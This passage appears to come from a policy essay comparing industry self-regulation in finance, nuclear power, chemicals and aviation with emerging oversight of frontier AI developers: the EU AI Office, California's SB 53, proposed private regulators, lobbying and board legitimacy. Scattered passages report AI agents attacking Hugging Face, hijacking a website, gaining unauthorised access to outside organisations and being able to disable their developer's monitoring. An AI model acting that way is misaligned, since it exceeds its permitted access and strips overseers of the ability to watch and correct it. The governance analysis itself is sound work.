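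In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the affair an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and blamed headquarters. He asked the company to send copies to the NRC's leaders, the plant's co-owners, every director and the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which already required INPO's reports as a condition of cover. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. In a later assessment, the NRC wrote that the company gave a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

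One case cannot show how much each kind of pressure achieved. But INPO had tried for more than two years to persuade the company with ratings, letters and meetings, and the executives changed course only when they could not reopen the plant without the state's consent. INPO's expertise then helped prevent a superficial fix, because Pate could tell the directors and the NRC that reorganising the same managers would not be enough.

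Utilities speak more freely when INPO keeps its inspection findings private, but this confidentiality also meant that people living near Peach Bottom did not learn in 1986 that experts had given the plant the worst possible rating.

The arrangement is under strain in 2026. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Newcomers have seen fewer of its benefits and are more likely to regard it as red tape. The NRC's chair has also defended plans for fewer public inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO works partly because the NRC backs it, using INPO's success as a reason to weaken the NRC could undermine both.

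### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Every member had to adopt it. But companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no company for falling short.

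Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions, and weighted each chemical by toxicity. Larger plants naturally emit more, so King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with their estimate for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared members' progress with that of non-members.

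Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with a poor record had good reason to join, because the programme's name gave them some protection from criticism whether or not they changed. Membership was not random, so it is difficult to prove that the programme itself slowed members' improvement. But the study is strong evidence that signing the code did not produce the promised improvement in emissions.

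Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reported, in 2013, that members' plants increased their toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study the same year, they found that members had substantially fewer accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies may likewise police themselves fairly well against faults that annoy their customers, but less well against dangers to the public.

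### Aircraft: Boeing's employees sign for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to act on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit of these employees, whose salaries Boeing paid, could find that part of a design met federal rules, and their finding counted as the government's.

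The 737 MAX went through this process. Its designers had added software that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA, and that some employees authorised to represent the FAA had failed to pass on what they knew. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

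These employees had more public authority than FINRA's inspectors and much more than INPO's, but their careers depended on the company they were checking. Boeing also had a commercial reason to finish quickly, because its European rival Airbus was already selling a more efficient version of a competing aircraft. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) put much of the blame on the FAA's underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had complained about repeatedly before the crashes.

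Aviation had a very good safety record for decades under delegation, so the crashes do not prove that delegation must fail. But they show that a private inspector needs protection from the company as well as backing from the state. Congress tried to provide some of that protection in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the people in these units individually and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

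### What the four industries suggest

| Industry | Must firms take part? | Who inspects? | What can happen to a firm that ignores the inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | Yes | FINRA's staff | FINRA can fine or expel it, subject to the SEC |
| Nuclear power | No, but every US operator does | INPO's staff and engineers from other utilities | Insurers and other utilities learn of a bad rating; the NRC can close the plant |
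| Chemicals, in the 1990s | Only to belong to the trade association | The firm itself | Nothing, in practice |
| Aircraft | Yes | At Boeing, the company's own employees | The FAA can refuse a certificate, if it hears of the problem |

Private regulation is most likely to work when firms cannot easily stay outside it, inspectors do not depend on the firm they inspect for their jobs, and a public authority can impose a penalty that the firm cannot ignore. Responsible Care had no effective penalty, and Boeing's unit lacked independence. Inspectors also need access to the firm's records and staff. INPO nearly failed to get this access at Peach Bottom, even though the plant was already closed. Four cases cannot prove that these conditions are sufficient, and the Madoff fraud suggests that they are not.

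Nuclear power had further advantages. One accident could turn the public against every plant, so each utility had a reason to care about the others' mistakes. Most utilities also had regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned without losing customers to a competitor. AI companies share the first concern to some extent, since a catastrophe at one could bring harsh regulation for all. But they compete fiercely, and a delay at one company gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Safer nuclear plants also tend to run with fewer interruptions, and INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Holding back a finished AI model seldom saves its developer money in this way.

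Unlike a single company's board, a body that covers a whole industry can ease this competitive pressure. If it requires every developer to do three more months of testing, none loses ground to the others. Inspectors who have seen several laboratories can also tell when one is unusually careless.

A board, however, can replace a chief executive, which INPO cannot do. Three sources of pressure contributed to Peach Bottom's recovery. INPO's inspectors told the directors what was wrong, the directors had authority over the executives, and the NRC kept the plant closed. This supports having a board work alongside a regulator, particularly if independent inspectors can take their findings directly to the board.

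### A FINRA for AI

Most leading AI developers already belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates their work on risk. Lawfare noted in April 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI did not belong, that membership was voluntary, and that the Forum had no statutory authority or government oversight. The Forum therefore resembles Responsible Care more than FINRA.

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a watchdog closer to FINRA. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and government agencies and national laboratories would help develop the tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped prepare a similar plan. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order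 for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had lost momentum.

Thomas offers the most detailed design. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A public supervisor would approve the private body's rules and could write its own if the body failed to act. Models would have to pass safety tests even if developers used them only internally, which would cover prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, far more than Congress normally allows for civil servants. A levy on suppliers of computing power would fund it, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

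Thomas also argues that a private regulator would be better protected from political interference. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but the president could not dismiss a private body's governors. This protection is limited because the legal doctrine that helped Alpine requires a public supervisor with real authority over the private body, and the president would control that supervisor.

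The small number of AI developers would also make the threat of expulsion hard to believe. FINRA supervises thousands of firms, and customers hardly notice when it expels one. An AI body would have perhaps half a dozen important members, and expelling one might disrupt hospitals, banks and government departments that use its models. Suspending a particular model until it passes a test would be a more credible penalty.

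### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that several private regulators compete for AI companies' business. They think that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, and that leaving the details to industry lets unelected people make decisions that belong to the public. The government would set the required results and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The private regulator would decide how to achieve the results, check its clients and be able to penalise them, while the government would audit the regulator and could revoke its licence.

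Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every developer of a leading model must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A public group of experts would license only companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The licensed companies would compete to find cheaper and better tests, and the experts would raise the standard as the methods improved.

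The scheme meets the condition of compulsory participation and could attract investors, as well as engineers who would never join a government agency. It can also work across borders, because each country can decide which private regulators it trusts without agreeing on common rules. But each company chooses and pays its own regulator, and can switch to another. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, with the licence guaranteeing quality. If the government cannot measure quality well, companies have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient regulator.

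They acknowledge this danger and cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave high ratings to bad securities and were paid by the banks that issued them. The agencies had no formal government oversight and little liability for their errors.

Hadfield and Clark also concede that competition may fail if there are only two or three AI companies in a field. Even five would support very few private regulators. If each regulator needs at least two clients to compare, five companies can support no more than two regulators:

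$$\frac{5}{2} = 2.5$$

A private regulator with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one of them left. It would therefore fear angering a client at least as much as it feared the government, unless the government audited its work closely and limited clients' freedom to switch regulators.

Results are also much harder to measure for catastrophic risks. A government can count self-driving car accidents to see whether one regulator's clients crash too often, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to find out which red-teaming company was careless. The expert group would have to judge the companies' methods instead, so the state would still need many of the skills it hoped to get from private regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme would still require public money and expertise. The scheme may therefore suit common, measurable harms better than the rare disasters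 that worry people most about leading AI models.

### Independent verification organisations

Several US states have taken up a milder version of this idea, in which private bodies called independent verification organisations assess AI systems after the state has checked the bodies' competence. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the plan that Fathom, a group campaigning for such bodies, originally had in mind. AI companies could volunteer for certification against a heightened standard of care and receive some protection from lawsuits in exchange.

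California's governor signed the most important of these bills, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing these organisations, but does not require any AI company to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version would have set up a state commission to publish safety standards. The final law omits the commission. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

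The protection from lawsuits has also shrunk. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat the developer's audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This weakens companies' incentive to take part, but it is a sensible change because a company should not be able to gain immunity by paying an inspector it selected.

Other states have gone less far. A Virginia law of April 2026 orders a commission to study the idea, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme the following month.

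California's independence rules address part of the problem that Boeing's unit had. An organisation may not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. It may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result, so a company cannot offer more money for a favourable assessment. The company can still hire a more lenient organisation the following year, whereas a broker cannot replace FINRA after a bad inspection.

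Even respected outsiders find it hard to avoid relying on the companies. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 in computing credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. This does not mean that METR softened its findings, but a small research group could hardly afford such work alone. A public fund or an industry-wide levy would let it investigate a company that preferred not to help.

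The state schemes currently lack the compulsion and penalties that supported private regulators elsewhere, but they could gain some of both without a new statute. The nuclear insurer required INPO's reports. If insurers similarly refused to cover AI developers that had no independent assessment, a voluntary audit would become difficult to avoid. Insurers might at least be able to use California's new criteria to decide which auditors to trust.

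Some California lawmakers have proposed the Assure Act, which would put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Before a model was ready for release, these auditors could notice warnings like those that OpenAI's staff missed in June 2026. As at Boeing, whether they would report such warnings freely depends on who can replace the auditors.

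## The state regulators of AI that exist, and their weaknesses

INPO could warn a nuclear operator for years, but only a public authority could close the plant. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to having such a power over AI. California and New York have weaker laws, and no US federal body has statutory power to approve or block a model. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's Trust seem weak compared with an ideal regulator, but the existing regulators share some of their weaknesses.

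### The EU AI Office

The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control among these risks.

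These duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the three powers the Office now has, in order of severity. It can demand documents. If those leave questions open, it can evaluate the model, using independent experts and the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

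The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendments gave the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

The Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients. In September, after further news about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

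The Office's first serious test involves OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The Office's questions to leading developers cover security, including whether models can break out of the environments they run in.

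Some lawyers argue that the Office has no authority over such incidents, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. That might exempt the unreleased prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes tests where agents break into another company's servers. It could also point out that OpenAI used a second model in the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) distinguishes this model from the unreleased one. If the lawyers are right, the EU's regulator has much the same gap in its authority as OpenAI's safety committee, whose clearest power is over releases.

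### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that develop the most advanced models and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

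California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They also send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law does not let any official block a release.

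SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own promises. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty, although only the attorney general can sue for it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Without such a law, a board could ignore a breach of the company's safety policy and outsiders could do little. The company can still rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause, but it must publish the change and a justification.

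That same month, a watchdog group made one of the first allegations under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its own framework had been ambiguous. A company has an advantage in such a dispute if it wrote the rule it must follow.

The attack on Hugging Face showed a larger gap. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 covers a limited set of incidents, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents had been taking a test, and nobody was physically hurt. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that heard Snow, said it was unclear "if anyone is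 actually complying with SB 53". The attorney general later had to sue OpenAI under general laws.

Two days after that lawsuit, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, under the headline *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If California adopts such standards, it will move from checking whether companies keep their own safety promises to setting minimum requirements itself.

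New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

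The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It cannot fine a company, delay a release or require a developer to submit a model. No AI statute authorizes the Trump administration's practice of approving some models before release either.

| Authority | What it can do | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
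|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, require safeguards or withdrawal | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcing since August 2026 |
| California, under SB 53 | Collect frameworks and incident reports; sue over breaches | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Collect frameworks and incident reports; sue over breaches | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Starts in January 2027 |
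| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models with the developer's agreement | None | Operating |

### Eleven days' revenue or twelve minutes'

The difference in penalties is easiest to see for one company. Suppose an AI developer earns $33.2 billion in nine months and continues at the same rate for a full year. The largest EU fine based on that year would be

$$\$33.2\text{ billion} \times \frac{12}{9} \times 0.03 \approx \$1.3\text{ billion}$$

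The EU's maximum penalty equals about eleven days of revenue. California's largest penalty for one violation, $1 million, equals about twelve minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeated violation equals about 36 minutes of revenue. California would have to prove more than 1,300 violations to reach the EU's maximum.

The EU figure is a maximum. The European Commission's *Article 101*, its online text of the provision on fines, requires the Commission to consider how serious and how long the breach was, and to hear from the company before fining it. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is only 1 per cent of its current revenue.

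The same maximum fine applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to its model. This could be the most useful part of the provision. California's attorney general needs a judge to enforce his subpoenas against OpenAI, but a company that withheld information from the AI Office would risk a fine even if its model proved safe.

Even a fine of $1.3 billion may not change a decision about a valuable model. It is less than a tenth of the $16.7 billion that the OpenAI Foundation would lose if a delay reduced OpenAI's valuation by 10 per cent. The threat to remove a model from the European market is therefore more serious than the fine. But the Commission would find that threat hard to carry out, because European companies that rely on the model would suffer too.

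In September, U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a different kind of penalty. Mills reports that their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted a year would cost a company about $91 million. A daily fine at least gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly.

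### Few experts and borrowed evidence

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office has 71 people in the two units that handle regulation and the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Christoph. California is further behind. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists".

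Low pay makes recruitment harder. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, while the FINRA-like body that Thomas proposes would pay engineers about $1 million. Employees of a leading AI company may also own shares worth many times their salary. Some experts will accept less money to work for the public, but an agency cannot count on finding dozens of them.

The pool of experts is small, as the contributors to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, illustrate. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge between government and industry, but they also mean that officials may be supervising former colleagues or future employers.

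A public-interest board can also be short of staff. Critics of the OpenAI Foundation found no public sign that it employed anyone to oversee safety, so it may have far fewer people than the AI Office's 71.

Regulators depend on the companies for evidence too. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the companies say. In July 2026 the state could do little to verify it. Officials learned about the attack on Hugging Face from public disclosures, and OpenAI set the terms of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had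 worked.

The EU has better tools for obtaining information beyond what a company reports. The AI Office can order an evaluation, and it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. But its small staff must still decide which of a company's many models and tests to examine, and officials cannot specifically request an internal prototype they do not know about.

### Slow laws, changing governments and borders

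The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but nobody could enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two years later. The EU has now postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for standalone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. OpenAI, by contrast, rewrote its monitoring procedures within weeks of the July attack. A company can relax such procedures just as quickly, so one advantage of slow rules is that managers cannot drop them during a bad quarter.

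A detailed rule can also become obsolete. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, defined the models it covered partly by the computing power used to train them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics argued this threshold might, as methods improved, cover routine work and miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. AEI concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for flexible standards but a weaker one against a power to halt a model in an emergency, which does not require the legislature to predict how the model will work.

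Federal AI policy in the United States has changed with the president. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered developers of very powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June, his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers that had planned around the old policy had no law they could use to hold the government to it.

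The federal government has also tried to override the states. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the government as actively opposing state regulation of the most advanced models because of concern that it would slow development. A single national law would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but blocking state laws before Congress passes one leaves nothing in their place.

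No election can replace the OpenAI Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees, so in principle they could be more consistent than a state regulator. There is little evidence of this so far, since both companies rewrote major safeguards within a few years under commercial pressure.

Borders limit both regulators and boards. The EU can keep a model off its market but cannot stop an American company from training it in Texas. Harm crosses borders more easily than regulation does. For example, Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. Anyone can download many capable models, including Chinese ones, and run them without the developer's help. Governments can at least negotiate common rules.

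### Lobbying, and companies that ask for rules

Industry pressure helped narrow California's law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it and eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned the next year with SB 53, which omitted both requirements.

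Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The second change helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The changes do not prove capture, since legislators may have found some of the companies' objections convincing, but people who might suffer from a future accident had no comparable lobby.

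Since then, several company leaders have asked for stronger rules. In August 2026 OpenAI publicly asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wants a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

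OpenAI's proposal would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Read literally, it might not cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because no third party would have lost data. That would be a serious omission, since OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to do this.

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with stronger safeguards required at each step, The Next Web reported. They wanted the laboratories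 to agree on these limits, so their plan would need a public authority to bind a developer that refused.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The objection is that expensive rules protect the companies that can already afford them. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made a similar point about OpenAI's request to California, saying it could create a "moat" against new competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

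The objection has some force, particularly if companies help to write technical standards that match what they already do. SB 53's revenue threshold partly answers it, because a start-up with sales of $50 million would be exempt from the law's main duties. Kimura himself accepts that a rule can help an established company and still be needed. A Google DeepMind employee gave the practical reason for a common rule by asking The Next Web's source, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

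A better way to detect capture is to look at which rules a company opposes. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. A company's support for a national law means little if its lobbyists use that law to remove state duties and then weaken the national version. Giving outside experts and smaller developers a formal role in writing the standards would reduce that danger.

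### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on the use of its Claude models. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a few days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, or declare it a risk to the military's supply chain.

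Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well. That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It said that Congress and an elected president set those limits, and that a commander cannot plan around software whose maker might object mid-mission. Officials also said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they had no wish to conduct it. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision. It also thought surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because the government may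 lawfully buy scattered data and AI could combine it into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a conflict than to the company's financial losses.

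The dispute suggests that the state will not always be more cautious than a company. It also shows that limits a company sets for itself can survive strong pressure, at least when its executives support them. The Trust played no visible part. In the same week, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training unilaterally, so it resisted pressure from its government more firmly than pressure from its competitors. Losing one customer was expensive, but Anthropic could still build its next model.

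The Pentagon acted as a customer and a military authority, not as a safety regulator, but an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would answer to the same president. If companies needed its licence to release a model, a president could withhold it until a company accepted a military contract on the government's terms. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the regulator refuse a licence only on safety grounds, requiring written reasons and giving companies a quick court appeal.

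## Whether a private board may decide for the public, and who can hold it to account

Americans can vote out a government that misuses its power over AI companies. They cannot vote out the directors of the OpenAI Foundation or the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who choose their own successors. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, an opinion piece, argues that democratic societies "cannot outsource the defence of their values to private companies". Applied to public-interest boards, the argument runs as follows:

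1. A decision that puts the public at serious risk needs authority from that public.
2. A board that chooses its own members has no such authority.
3. A state regulator can have it.
4. So even a wise and powerful board cannot replace a regulator.

Improving the board could address complaints about weak powers or conflicts of interest, but not this objection. If the argument is sound, the country would still need a regulator even if the board employed a hundred engineers, could stop any model and never made a mistake.

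### Who may accept a risk for other people

People may choose to risk their own lives, but they may not make that choice for others. Nobody can ask millions of people one by one whether they accept a danger, so elections and laws have to stand in for their consent.

Expertise does not by itself give a board the authority to decide for the public. Tests may show how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but not how much of that danger is worth accepting for faster medical research. A duty to serve the public interest doesn't settle that question either, because the term has no universal definition, as *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out. Sarah Kreps of Cornell doubts that AI companies are well placed to define it. She told the Associated Press that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

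Many companies impose risks on strangers without asking permission. Carmakers do this to pedestrians, but under safety standards, liability rules and traffic laws that elected legislatures can change, whereas the law sets far fewer limits on how dangerous an AI model may be. A legislature that leaves something legal has, to some extent, made a choice, and California's governor certainly made one when he vetoed SB 1047. But allowing a product to be sold is not the same as judging its risks acceptable, and Congress has yet to decide on the bills that would create an AI regulator.

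A board's defenders can also say that it governs only its own company. That justifies withholding a model, because outsiders have no right to the product, but approving a dangerous model can harm people who have never dealt with the company. Boards may therefore be stricter than the law, but they lack the authority to decide how much danger the public must bear, even though their approval does decide it in a country without a regulator.

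### Ben Bernanke's two jobs

Perhaps a democracy can accept a self-selecting board if it can accept an independent central bank, whose unelected officials can put thousands of people out of work by raising interest rates. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes how Congress insulated the US Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president needs good cause to dismiss them, and the bank funds itself from interest on the government securities it holds.

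Bernanke has served on both a public board and a private one with a public mission. When he chaired the Federal Reserve, Congress had told the bank to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and could change those goals. The president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him for each of his two terms, and he testified to Congress twice a year. He brings the same expertise to Anthropic's Trust, but with less public oversight. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The Trust's purpose comes from its founders, and he owes no public body a regular account of how he pursues it.

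Public authority therefore requires a chain of delegation that leads back to voters, though not an election for every post. The Trust has no such chain. The OpenAI Foundation comes a little closer, because two elected attorneys general negotiated some of its terms in the 2025 memorandum and the parallel Delaware statement. But they were supervising a charity, and no legislature had told them how much danger from AI to allow.

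For most American agencies, *Trump v. Slaughter* has shortened that chain by letting the president dismiss their heads at will. The Supreme Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence the same day, 29 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects *Slaughter* to cover commissions that issue binding rules, decide claims and sue in federal court. An AI commission would probably do all three. Because an elected president could dismiss its members at any time, they would have a strong claim to public authority but little protection from improper pressure.

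### Can a board earn the right to decide?

Some private regulators win acceptance without a mandate from voters. In *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, describes a regulator as legitimate to the extent that the people around it accept its right to govern. They may accept it because they think it follows proper legal procedures, has just aims, represents them, or is effective. A board with deep expertise and a good safety record could win acceptance for the last of these reasons.

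Black also saw that different groups can make incompatible demands on a regulator, so that satisfying one group loses it the support of another. OpenAI's board lost the support of its staff in November 2023 by doing what it thought the mission required. An AI company's board needs employees and investors to accept its authority every day, but may hardly notice whether the people at risk accept it.

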